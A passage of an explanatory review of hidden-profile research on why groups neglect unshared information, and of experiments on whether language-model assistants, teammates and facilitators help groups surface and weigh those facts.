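# Do AI advisors bring out the information that human groups neglect?

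## Hidden profiles and why groups miss them

A hidden profile is a group decision task in which the facts each member holds favour a wrong option, and only the members' combined facts reveal the best one. Social psychologists have used such tasks since the 1980s to study committees, hiring panels, medical teams and other groups whose members arrive with different facts. Some facts are shared, meaning every member knows them before the discussion, and others are unshared, meaning only one member does. Groups usually choose wrongly. They talk mostly about what everybody already knew, and the facts that could have changed the decision either never come up or are given little weight.

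An assistant built on a large language model can read every document that a committee's members have read between them, and it can question each member, so it might bring out facts that people neglect. It might also go along with the majority, or the group might ignore a fact that only the assistant has. Which of these is likely depends a good deal on why people fail at hidden-profile tasks.

### Two candidates and three judges

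*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) illustrates a hidden profile with a small example. Three judges choose between candidate A, who has six assets and three faults, and candidate B, who has three assets and six faults. If every fact counts equally, A is clearly better. But all three judges know A's faults and B's assets, while A's assets and B's faults are divided among them, so each judge knows only two of each.

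| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three judges hold | 3 faults | 3 assets | B |
| Facts that only one judge holds (for each judge) | 2 assets | 2 faults | A |
| Everything one judge sees | 2 assets, 3 faults | 3 assets, 2 faults | B |
| All facts pooled | 6 assets, 3 faults | 3 assets, 6 faults | A |

Each judge has read the evidence correctly and prefers B, so a vote would unanimously pick the wrong option. Their agreement is also very weak evidence for B, because it comes from the same six shared facts, counted three times.

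Experimenters compare the hidden profile with a full profile, which is the same task with every fact given to every member from the start. This comparison shows whether a group's wrong choice comes from how the facts were distributed or from the candidates themselves. If groups pick A with a full profile and B with a hidden one, the distribution of facts caused the difference.

In many group decisions, each member's own facts already point to the best option, so a quick vote gives the right answer. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, observe that a laborious exchange of facts cannot improve the decision in such cases, though people may learn something from it. With a hidden profile, discussion could be worth the effort, because neither a member deciding alone nor a vote would find the best option. That is why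 researchers have studied hidden profiles so much, and why a poor result on them is discouraging for committees.

### The 1985 experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this problem in the laboratory by asking psychology students at Miami University to act as a political caucus and choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate was described by sixteen facts. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative facts, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, and a fact counted as positive if they found the trait both desirable and important on average. The 228 participants read their descriptions and privately recorded an initial preference (the option a member favours before discussion begins). They then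 returned the descriptions, wrote down what they remembered, and met in groups of four to agree on a candidate.

In some groups, every member saw the full profile. In the others, each member saw all four of A's negative facts but only two of the eight positive ones. Stasser and Titus made two versions of these partial profiles. In one, every member's description favored B, with all four of B's positive facts but only one negative fact. In the other, two members had reason to prefer B and two had reason to prefer C. In both versions, the four members together held every fact, and Stasser and Titus told them that their colleagues might know things they did not.

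| Distribution of the facts | Members favouring A before discussion | Members favouring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Hidden profile, all members nudged towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Hidden profile, members split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

With a hidden profile, support for A fell slightly during the discussion, when it should have risen steeply. Only seven of the 38 hidden-profile groups that reached a decision chose A, and all seven included at least two people who had liked A from the start. Across the whole experiment, 52 of 56 groups chose the candidate with the most initial support in the private questionnaires, or one of two candidates who tied for it.

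Stasser and Titus had expected the split groups to do better, reasoning that people who disagree will look for more facts, but these groups did no better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, later found that dissent does help, mainly by making groups discuss more. It became one of several remedies that researchers have tried on human groups.

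The memory tests give some idea of what the groups discussed. Each member of a hidden-profile group could have learned six more of A's good points from the others, and several of the favourite's faults. After the discussion, members did not remember a significantly larger share of the favourite's faults, or of the rejected candidates' good points, than before. They did remember more of the favourite's good points, most of which they had known beforehand.

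One concern with this experiment is that judging a student president is partly a matter of taste. Even with a full profile, 17% of the groups passed over A. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (2008) by attaching a numerical rating to each characteristic and paying participants for finding the optimal candidate. Preferences became much more uniform, but groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing blindly. Lightle and colleagues point to the limits of memory, since even willing people cannot share what they have forgotten.

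Brodbeck and colleagues put the usual success rate of groups without special help between 0 and 30%. The tasks include business decisions, personnel selection, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation, and the participants include experienced practitioners as well as students. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, however, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) gave groups of three to six people a hidden profile about a university appointment, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly. Participants could keep written notes, and they knew that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute should count equally. Those conditions reduce the burden on memory and remove most of the room for argument about values, which may be why the groups did so much better. Committees at work seldom have such certainty about their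 task.

### Why shared facts come up more often

Forgetting and chance partly explain why groups miss hidden profiles. Stasser and Titus reasoned that group members mention only a sample of what they know, so a fact that several members know has more chances to come up than a fact that only one knows.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each member who holds a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a given holder stays silent is 1 − p, and the chance that all n holders stay silent is (1 − p)^n. So the fact comes up with probability

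1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they hold (p = 0.3), a fact that all three members hold comes up 66% of the time, and an unshared fact 30% of the time. The shared-information bias, the tendency of groups to mention and repeat shared facts more than unshared ones, would therefore appear even if the members had ordinary memories and nobody was hiding information or trying to please the others.

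Measuring the bias in a real discussion takes a little care, because the numbers of shared and unshared facts usually differ. In the example of the three judges there are six shared facts and twelve unshared ones. A group that mentioned four of each would look balanced, though it had covered two thirds of the shared facts and only one third of the unshared. The usual remedy is to work with those proportions. One takes the share of the shared facts that the group mentioned and divides it by the sum of that share and the corresponding share for unshared facts:

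bias = (share of shared facts mentioned) ÷ (share of shared facts mentioned + share of unshared facts mentioned).

A result of 50% means no bias. The group that mentioned four of each scores 67%, and the sampling formula with p = 0.3 gives 69%. The bias shrinks as people mention more of what they know. At p = 0.6 the expected figure is 61%, and at p = 1, when everybody mentions everything, it is 50%.

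If we apply the formula to the judges' problem with p = 0.3, the discussion brings up, on average, about 2.0 of A's three faults and 1.8 of A's six assets. Someone who knew nothing beforehand and counted only what people said would put A slightly behind B. But the judges can add what they hear to what they already know. Each starts with two of A's assets and hears on average 1.2 of the other four, which makes 3.2 assets against three faults. By the same count, B ends with three assets and 3.2 faults. So the average judge should just about switch to A, provided that new facts get their full weight. Below p = 0.25, the average judge would not switch even with that full weight.

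Forgetfulness can bring a group close to the wrong answer, but when members are moderately candid, it takes something else to make the group choose it. Stasser and Titus already suspected this, and their model includes a preference effect as well as the sampling effect. Members more easily recall facts that suit their current favourite, and they feel expected to argue for it. In a hidden profile the current favourite is the wrong option, so both effects make the group more likely to choose it.

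### Bargaining, biased talk and distrust of new facts

Brodbeck and colleagues gathered the later findings into what they call the information asymmetries model. It has three parts.

Groups bargain when they could be pooling facts. Members start by saying which option they like, find out what the majority prefers, and settle on that. Brodbeck and colleagues call this a negotiation focus. They cite a study of juries in which about a third of the panels worked this way, with early and frequent votes, while another third went through the evidence first. Time pressure encourages a negotiation focus. Brodbeck and colleagues describe an experiment by Gigone and Hastie in which groups made on average 36 decisions in 56 minutes and paid little attention to anything except one another's opinions. Early agreement also encourages it, and members of a hidden profile group who all lean the same way agree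 from the start.

Bargaining also does harm by cutting discussion short. Groups tend to go through the shared facts early, and as fewer of these remain, the next new fact is increasingly likely to be an unshared one. A group that votes after ten minutes may therefore stop at about the point where the discussion would have become useful.

When groups do exchange facts, they favor shared ones. Brodbeck and colleagues divide this shared-information bias into two steps: members are more likely to mention shared facts than unshared ones, and more likely to repeat them once mentioned. Members are also more likely to mention and repeat facts that support their initial preferences than facts that oppose them. Some of this may be strategic. People like to look competent and consistent, so a person who has just argued for B has a reason not to mention B's faults.

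The rest of the model concerns how each listener judges the facts they hear. Group members find a shared fact more credible because others can confirm it, an effect researchers call social validation. An unshared fact rests on one person's word, unless that person can produce a document. People also give more credit to facts they held before the meeting than to facts they hear from others. Brodbeck and colleagues treat this as a separate mechanism, since experimenters have found each effect with the other held constant. Finally, listeners scrutinise whatever contradicts their preference and readily accept whatever supports it. An unshared fact in a hidden profile is typically at a disadvantage in all three ways, because nobody else can confirm it, it is new to the listeners, and it supports the option that nobody wants.

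The model predicts that the harm accumulates because its parts reinforce one another. Members are less inclined to mention a fact they find less credible, and a group that votes early never reaches the stage at which unshared facts would have come up. Brodbeck and colleagues acknowledge, however, that researchers had not tested every link between the model's parts.

Talking about shared facts is still useful because it gives a group common ground and helps members understand each other. It also doesn't harm the decision when every member's own facts already favour the best option.

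### Repetition counts as evidence

Groups repeat shared facts, and repetition matters even without a group. Fiedler and colleagues had people listen alone to a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, while applicant B had three of each. The recording then repeated some of the points in slightly different words, so listeners heard good points about B seven times and bad points about D four times without learning anything new.

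On a scale from 0 to 100, listeners who heard no repetitions rated D at 60 and B at 46. Those who heard the repetitions rated the two about equally, with B at 56 and D at 55. Fiedler and colleagues plainly told another group not to let repeated statements affect their evaluation. That group rated B at 60 and D at 55, so the warning did not reduce the effect of the repetitions.

Social validation might explain this effect, since the repetitions came from different voices and could have sounded like independent witnesses. In a second experiment, the same speaker therefore made each repetition. Listeners became better at telling the stronger applicants from the weaker ones, and D regained the lead, but repetition distorted their judgments about as much as before. In a third experiment, telling listeners that the speakers who repeated themselves had a personal stake in the choice counteracted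 the distortion. They lowered B's rating to 53 and gave D a 66. They still recalled repeated facts about twice as often as unrepeated ones (11% against 5%), just as listeners without the warning did.

Participants in these experiments did not talk to anyone, so we cannot tell from them how much of a committee's failure comes from repetition. The experiments do show that repetition alone can distort the judgement of a listener who has heard every fact. They also suggest that asking people to be careful is a weak remedy, so a reminder at the start of a meeting may not fix the problem.

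### What the pooled studies add

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. Sharika and colleagues cite it as showing that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. The gap in the 1985 experiment was smaller, 83% against 18%, or a factor of between four and five. Lu, Yuan and McLeod also found that how much of the available unshared information a group covered predicted a good decision better than how much of its discussion it devoted to unshared information.

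The bias measure given above doesn't capture that distinction. A group that mentions every fact scores 50%, but so does a group that mentions only one in ten of its shared facts and one in ten of its unshared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same distinction within a single experiment. Three-person groups decided which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award, with half of the facts shared and the rest divided among the members. The groups talked more about the shared facts, as usual, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise blame poor decisions more on too little pooling than on biased pooling. This suggests that an assistant would help a group more by bringing out one more unshared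 fact than by getting people to stop going over the shared ones.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) covers a broader set of 72 studies, with 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. Not all of the groups faced hidden profiles. After correction for unreliable measurement, information sharing of any kind correlated with team performance at 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that not everyone held, and 0.32 for openness in general, meaning how broadly and freely a team communicates.

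Openness was more closely related to cohesion, the sense of belonging together, than the sharing of unshared facts was (0.31 against 0.11). So a team can communicate a lot, and enjoy it, without sharing much of the information that improves decisions. An assistant that made meetings livelier and friendlier might get excellent reviews for doing so without helping the group uncover the hidden profile.

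Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also confirmed the bias. In hidden-profile tasks, they found a correlation of 0.69 between whether members held a fact in common and how long they discussed it. The correlation was 0.62 for tasks with a demonstrably correct answer and 0.86 for matters of judgement, though the latter figure is based on only four studies. Teams also exchanged more information when their members were similar and when each member could have found the right answer alone, so the teams with the most to gain from exchanging information did so least.

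I would not lean too hard on the exact sizes.

The link between sharing and performance was strongest for subjective ratings of the team (0.51) and weakest for objective measures such as profit or a simulation score (0.21). Many of the studies of openness relied on team members' later accounts of themselves, and people who know their team did well may remember it as more communicative than it was.

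### Surfacing, integration and the place of an AI

An unshared fact can improve a decision only if somebody states it where the others can see it (surfacing) and the others give it its proper weight (integration). The sampling model covers only surfacing. Social validation and the preference for one's own facts mainly affect integration, and bargaining interferes with both. Integration can fail even when every fact has surfaced. *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) found that people hardly ever solve hidden profiles even when they have read a full exchange of the facts.

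An AI can take three quite different positions in such a group, and the example of the three judges shows that its position matters a great deal.

A fully informed AI has all the facts that are spread across the human members. In the example, it has all eighteen, and its count favours A before the discussion starts. Each unshared fact also now has two holders, one person and the AI. If the AI were as likely as a person to mention a given fact, with p = 0.3, the chance that an unshared fact comes up would rise from 30% to 51%. If it listed every fact, the chance would be 100%. Whether these facts come up therefore depends on what designers and users ask the AI to write. Integrating them into the group's decision is harder, because three people who agree on B will hear from a single dissenter that A is better.

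A partly informed AI has only one member's share of the information. If it takes the place of one judge, it holds ten facts, including two assets of A and two faults of B that nobody else knows about. On balance, its facts favour B, as everyone else's do. To help the group, it has to volunteer the four facts only it has, even though they count against the option it would itself recommend, and the people have to take them into account even though they can't confirm them. Either step can fail, just as it can among human members.

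An AI facilitator has no facts about the candidates, so it cannot tell the group that A is better. It can ask each judge for facts the others may not know, keep a list, or delay the vote until everyone has answered. It can help only by getting people to state facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, so an experimenter has to count those facts as well as the correct decisions.

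## Four views of what an AI advisor adds to a group

Researchers disagree about which of these positions an AI should take, largely because they disagree about what stops a group from using the facts its members have. Some expect the AI to supply facts that people leave out. Others expect groups not to use the AI's own facts. Some think the AI would help more by running the discussion, and others doubt that bringing out more facts will change many decisions. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and several of the papers below contain arguments for two.

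### The AI supplies the missing facts

The optimistic argument starts from the reasons why people stay silent. They forget things, they avoid undermining a position they have just taken, and a fact that only one person knows has only one chance to come up. The argument then needs three premises about the AI:

1. It keeps every fact it has available throughout the discussion.
2. It has no reputation in the group and no earlier position to defend, so it has no motive to hold anything back.
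3. Once it has stated a fact, people can use that fact as they would use one from a colleague.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, come closest to making this case in full. They write that "unlike humans, AI team members do not tend to withhold unshared information", and that their human teammates' discussion biases do not affect them. They therefore predict that even a partly informed AI will reduce the shared-information bias, and that a fully informed one will reduce it more. In the example of the three judges, a partly informed AI would leave eight of the twelve unshared facts for the two remaining judges to bring out.

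Zercher and colleagues also expect an AI to make groups bargain less. A fully informed AI would recommend the option that no member prefers, so the members would have to look at the evidence to decide whether the AI is wrong. They might not have done that if they had all agreed. A partly informed AI, however, would tend to recommend the same wrong option that the members prefer, and Zercher and colleagues acknowledge that its advice could confirm what people already think. They still predict that it will reduce bargaining somewhat, which is hard to reconcile with that concession, since the advice might just as easily add to the support for the wrong option.

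The premise about reputation has some support from potential users. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) asked students what they would want from an AI in their project teams. One thought it could challenge the team "with relatively little baggage", but several doubted that its challenges would deserve much weight, and one pointed out that an AI cannot take responsibility for its suggestions. The students were imagining a future system, so their answers don't show how they would behave with a real one. Still, the answers suggest a problem for the argument, which is that having nothing at stake may make it easier for the AI to raise an awkward fact but harder to get the group to accept it.

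If the AI does supply facts, it should probably do so early. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan ran an online experiment on product development in which a chatbot shared critical information in either the first or the second half of the discussion. Teams that received it in the first half made better decisions. Because Yan chose when the chatbot shared the information, the experiment tests how teams use it but doesn't test whether a model would offer it unprompted.

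Some encouraging evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped professionals at Procter & Gamble bridge the divisions between their departments. But general knowledge of a colleague's field may be enough for that, whereas solving a hidden profile requires particular facts that the model must be given.

### The AI's facts stay buried

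A model may omit a fact even when it has no incentive to hide it. People usually consult a chat assistant by typing a question, and a good answer to that question can leave out information the group needs.

The example of the three judges shows how this could happen. Every fact in B's favour (B's three assets and A's three faults) is shared, and every fact in A's favour is unshared. Suppose the judges, who all prefer B, ask a fully informed AI to set out the case for B. A complete and accurate answer contains only the six facts they all already know. The other twelve come up only if somebody asks for the case against B or the AI adds them unprompted.

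The pessimistic argument has two premises. Groups ask questions that reflect what they already prefer, and models answer those questions without working out what the group is missing. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) argue for the second premise in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In their account, models are good at integrating facts that are already in the open but poor at exploration, which means finding out what other members know. Models fail to consider what others might know and have not yet said, so they agree too early, based on shared evidence.

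The importance of a fact can depend on facts that somebody else holds. In one of the tasks used by Li and colleagues, a group has to choose an evacuation route. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts are a strong reason to avoid the bridge, but each is less alarming alone. Members who mention only what seems decisive might therefore leave out the fact they hold. To avoid this, they have to mention facts whose importance is still unclear, or ask what the others know about the river.

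Li and colleagues studied groups made up only of AI models, which were not told that their information differed. A human committee can tell its AI that the AI has facts that nobody else has, or ask for those facts. Their argument therefore applies most directly to an AI that people consult without giving it such instructions.

An AI might also leave people less room to say what they know, if the results of one study are typical. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, compared student teams that included an AI with all-human teams. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, reports that the AI talked the most and contributed the least new information, while the students became less responsive to one another. Graffius, a consultant, objects that the researchers tested only one small model, with a fixed persona and a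 limit of 50 tokens (a few dozen words) on its replies. A quieter or more capable AI might behave differently.

### The AI manages the discussion

Giving the AI any facts at all may be a mistake. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) assume that the members of a group already have the facts they need between them, and that the problem lies in their conversation. They add that a language model can follow the conversation closely enough to notice when it goes wrong and step in. If the AI supplied the answer, people might rely on it too much, lose interest in the decision, or agree before they had compared their different views.

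Córdova and colleagues name three ways in which discussions fail, and give their AI facilitator a response to each.

| Problem in the discussion | What the AI facilitator does |
|---|---|
| Members lose track of many facts about several options | Summarises what people have said |
| Quiet members never mention what they know | Prompts them to contribute |
| The group settles on an early favourite | Plays devil's advocate for another option |

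Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, make a similar case using a distinction from the study of meetings. A facilitator can make process interventions, such as keeping time, managing turns or helping the group pull its points together, or content interventions, such as adding information or recommending an option. Hidden profiles seem well suited to process interventions, because the group can in principle find the right answer without outside information. Alsobay and colleagues also think a model could be better than a person at some parts of facilitation, such as keeping track of who has spoken in a fast discussion.

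An AI facilitator does not have to match a skilled human to be worth having, because human facilitators are too expensive for most ordinary meetings. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 professional facilitators in the United States and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. Córdova and colleagues compare their AI with no facilitator at all, since most groups work without one.

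Process and content are harder to separate than this argument implies. An AI playing devil's advocate proposes an option, which looks a lot like content even if the AI doesn't know whether the option is good. A summary repeats some facts and omits others. If the group has mostly discussed shared facts, an accurate summary will mostly repeat shared facts, and Fiedler and colleagues found that repetition alone changes people's judgements.

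There is also reason to doubt that a devil's advocate helps. Brodbeck and colleagues observe that simulated dissent does not seem to improve group decisions the way genuine disagreement does. But they were writing about people told to disagree, and an AI that chooses when to object and responds to what members have just said may be more effective. The first experiments with AI facilitators have produced conflicting results on whether better discussions lead to better decisions.

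### Groups misjudge the facts they hear

All of this may matter less if people discount the facts that others bring up. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that for a group to do better than its members would alone, it has to discuss enough information and its members have to think about that information enough, both without favouring one side. An AI that brings up more facts helps with the discussion, but it may not improve how members think about those facts afterwards.

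The problem begins with the initial preference. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) explain in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that people scrutinize facts that go against their preference more closely, and so find more weaknesses in them, even when they are trying to be fair. After many such judgements, the evidence for the preferred option looks stronger than it is.

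When readers of a full exchange of information still chose wrongly, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt attributed the errors to the readers' initial preferences. But their transcripts included people confirming one another's shared facts, so social validation could also have caused the errors. To separate the two explanations, Faulmüller and colleagues gave 90 students partial information about three candidates for a professorship, followed by a transcript of an imaginary discussion that contained all 35 facts. Candidate A was the best overall, but the imaginary colleagues' facts favoured B.

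The students whose first set of facts favoured C were the informative case. They should switch to A if they weighed everything properly, move to B if confirmation by others was the problem, and stay with C if they were attached to their initial preference. A second experiment removed the conversational format in case it had made the facts harder to compare. Faulmüller and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that people can be attached to an initial preference without social validation or discussion. They estimate that almost half of all groups would still fail at a hidden profile if they exchanged every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly.

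This is discouraging for AI advisors, because a fully informed AI's list of all the facts would be much like the material those students read. Yet the same estimate implies that slightly more than half of the groups would succeed, well above the usual rate. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that bringing out every fact would still help a good deal. *Process gains in group decision making* likewise concludes that a useful tool has to deal with both the faults in the discussion and the limits of individual members.

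Timing could also weaken the objection, because people can only defend an initial preference if they have one. An AI that gave everyone the pooled facts before they had made up their minds would turn the hidden profile into a full profile. This is easy when the AI has all the facts in advance, but much harder when some of them exist only in people's memories.

### How the views fit together

Much of the disagreement is about whether the bigger obstacle is getting unshared facts stated or getting the group to weigh them properly. Let s be the chance that somebody states a given unshared fact, and w the chance that the group gives it proper weight once stated. The probability that both happen is s × w. An AI that made sure somebody stated every fact would raise this probability to w, while one that made sure the group weighed every stated fact properly would raise it to s. Getting facts stated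 is therefore the bigger obstacle whenever s is smaller than w.

Suppose that s is 0.3, as in the judges' example, and that w is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. An unshared fact is then both raised and properly weighed 15% of the time. Perfect surfacing would increase this to 50%, and perfect weighing only to 30%. But once an AI lists every fact, s is 1 and any remaining failures come from weighing. Faulmüller and colleagues' argument therefore becomes more important as AI gets better at supplying facts.

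The two chances may not be independent. People may give less weight to a fact when only the AI can confirm it, so an AI could raise s while lowering w. A facilitator who delays the vote might raise both.

Some of these views are compatible. A fully informed AI could help a group even if a partly informed one would leave its facts unused, and facilitation could bring out more facts even if people then misjudge them. The sharpest conflict is between Zercher and colleagues, who assume that even a partly informed AI will offer what it knows, and Li and colleagues, who think that models often fail to do so. The views also conflict in practice, because a designer has to decide whether to give the AI the facts. An AI could both facilitate and advise, but the group might then defer to it, which Córdova and colleagues want to avoid.

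### The questions that divide them

Experiments can help to settle five questions:

- Do language models volunteer facts that only they hold? If they don't, adding a well-informed AI to a meeting will achieve little unless somebody asks it the right question or its designers tell it to speak up.
- Does a recommendation carry the facts behind it? An AI can recommend A without giving the group any reason to change its mind. In experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), people who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. An early recommendation from an AI might have the same effect.
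- Do teams use a fact that only the AI holds? Zercher and colleagues themselves suspect that people will mistake such a fact for an error. Since language models do sometimes invent things, this suspicion is not unreasonable, and a team needs some way to tell a rare fact from a false one.
- Does an AI facilitator improve decisions, or only discussions? A group can hear from everyone, share more facts and still choose the wrong option.
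- Do laboratory results apply at work? Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch argue that the lessons of hidden profiles extend to group decisions in general. But colleagues at work often know who is an expert in what, can look things up, and may have to live with a decision that has no agreed right answer.

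## Do language models volunteer what only they know?

An AI can help a committee with a hidden profile only if the facts it holds come up in the discussion. Zercher and colleagues expect that they will, while Li and colleagues expect that they often won't. So far, the experiments support Li and colleagues for models released up to 2025, but results for newer models are more mixed. Most of the experiments leave out either the people or the unshared facts, so they are easy to overinterpret.

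### The AI teammate that talked the most

Nixon and colleagues' experiment, in which the AI talked more than anyone else but contributed the least, took place at the University of California, Irvine, in autumn 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 80 undergraduates worked in 33 groups. Each group had about eighteen minutes in a shared chat window to decide whether to send a rescue team up a mountain for a stranded climber as a storm built. Seventeen groups had three students each. In the other sixteen, two students worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model given the persona of a peer named "Clever Lamarr". Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route.

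Nixon and colleagues measured new information with Group Communication Analysis, which compares the content of each person's messages with what came before. One of the method's scores is newness, which *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, defines as the tendency to provide new information or to echo what anyone has already said. The AI talked the most in all sixteen of its teams, but its newness was significantly lower than its student teammates'.

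The AI seems to have had no information of its own to volunteer. Graffius describes everyone as working on the same dilemma, and neither Graffius nor SmarterArticles mentions any fact that the researchers gave to the AI alone. The low newness score therefore shows that the model repeated and rephrased what was already in the chat, not that it withheld a fact. Newness also measures a speaker's tendency to add new information rather than the total added, so a very talkative member can score low and still have added a fair amount by the end.

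Choi and colleagues had found much the same with a larger model. They put 179 students into 37 all-human teams and 37 teams with a GPT-4 teammate, and asked each team to rank fifteen salvaged items by their importance for survival after a crash landing. The AI's newness was 0.45, compared with 0.58 for its human teammates and 0.55 for students in the all-human teams. Its messages were about three times as long as its human teammates' messages, although the researchers had told it to keep its replies short and natural. Again, all team members worked from the same task description.

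These two experiments are better evidence about repetition than about omission. Repetition could still do harm in a hidden profile, since it would mostly give extra weight to shared facts. But the students who worked with Nixon and colleagues' AI scored about as high on newness as students in all-human teams. They responded to each other less (0.065 against 0.098 on the responsivity score), though each had only one human teammate to respond to instead of two.

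### One person and one model

When somebody asks a chatbot about their symptoms, only they know what hurts, but the chatbot has a good deal of medical knowledge that they lack. A useful answer needs both. Such a conversation tests whether knowledge on one side reaches the other, though it isn't a full hidden profile, because nobody has arranged the facts to favour a wrong answer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command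 R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

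The transcripts show where the knowledge went missing. Bean and colleagues searched each conversation for any mention of a relevant condition.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentions one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 percentage points disappeared before the model mentioned anything relevant, and at least another 34 disappeared between the model's messages and the person's final answer. In the product s × w from the previous section, s was about 0.69 and w was at most about 0.5. The true w was lower if some participants named a condition they had thought of themselves.

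Only the earlier loss bears on volunteering, and much of it began with the user. Bean and colleagues read thirty of the transcripts. In sixteen, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information, and the user added more symptoms later in just seven of those. Several people mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to raise anything else. A committee that asks its AI for the case for B restricts it in a similar way, but more severely. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

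A doctor would have asked more questions. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and they think an AI for patients will need the same skill. The models in this experiment stated what they knew fairly reliably when they had the facts, but they didn't do enough to get the facts. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are old, and newer ones would probably do better on the medicine. Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone would improve the conversations, since their three models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them.

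They also replaced the human participants with models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did, and did poorly on different scenarios. So experiments on groups made up only of models, which supply most of the remaining evidence, may be a poor guide to conversations that include a person.

### Sixty-five hidden profiles for groups of models

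Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, the most direct test of whether models pool what they know. It has 65 hidden-profile tasks. The researchers designed three and adapted five from experiments on people. For the rest, GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and the researchers kept 57 that copies of GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given every fact and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's share.

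The evacuation task described earlier is one of the three they designed. The town must evacuate to North Hill, East Town or West City. All four members know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, that East Town has volunteers waiting and that West City's hotels have supplies ready. But North Hill is the right choice, because people can still drive there, while the bridge to West City is about to flood and the tunnel to East Town is unsafe because a burning supply truck was heading for it. Each of the four members holds one piece of the information about these two dangers.

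In each session, several copies of one model, usually four, each read its own portion of the facts, chose an option, exchanged messages for several rounds and chose again. Averaged over fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, the groups chose the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single model with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The second figure is partly a result of task selection, because Li and colleagues excluded tasks that GPT-4.1 could not solve with full information. But the selection didn't affect what happened in the discussions.

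The models varied widely. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when it had every fact. Discussion made no difference to GPT-5-Nano's score. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than when it had every fact, so a model that can solve the problem alone does not necessarily solve it in a group.

Li and colleagues also gave their three original tasks to groups of people.

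| | Before discussion | After discussion | Full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| Groups of GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People closed a little over half of the gap between their performance alone and their performance with every fact, while GPT-4.1 closed less than a third. This comparison covers only three tasks and one model, so the people's 38.5% and the fifteen models' 30.1% do not show that the two are nearly level. The people also scored lower with full information, so they were worse at working out the answer but better at sharing the facts.

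### Why the groups of models failed

Li and colleagues changed the procedure for 18 of the tasks to find out whether the groups were failing to share information or failing to integrate it. In one version, software attached everything an agent knew to its opening message, so the agent no longer chose what to disclose. In another, an extra agent summarised the stated facts after each round.

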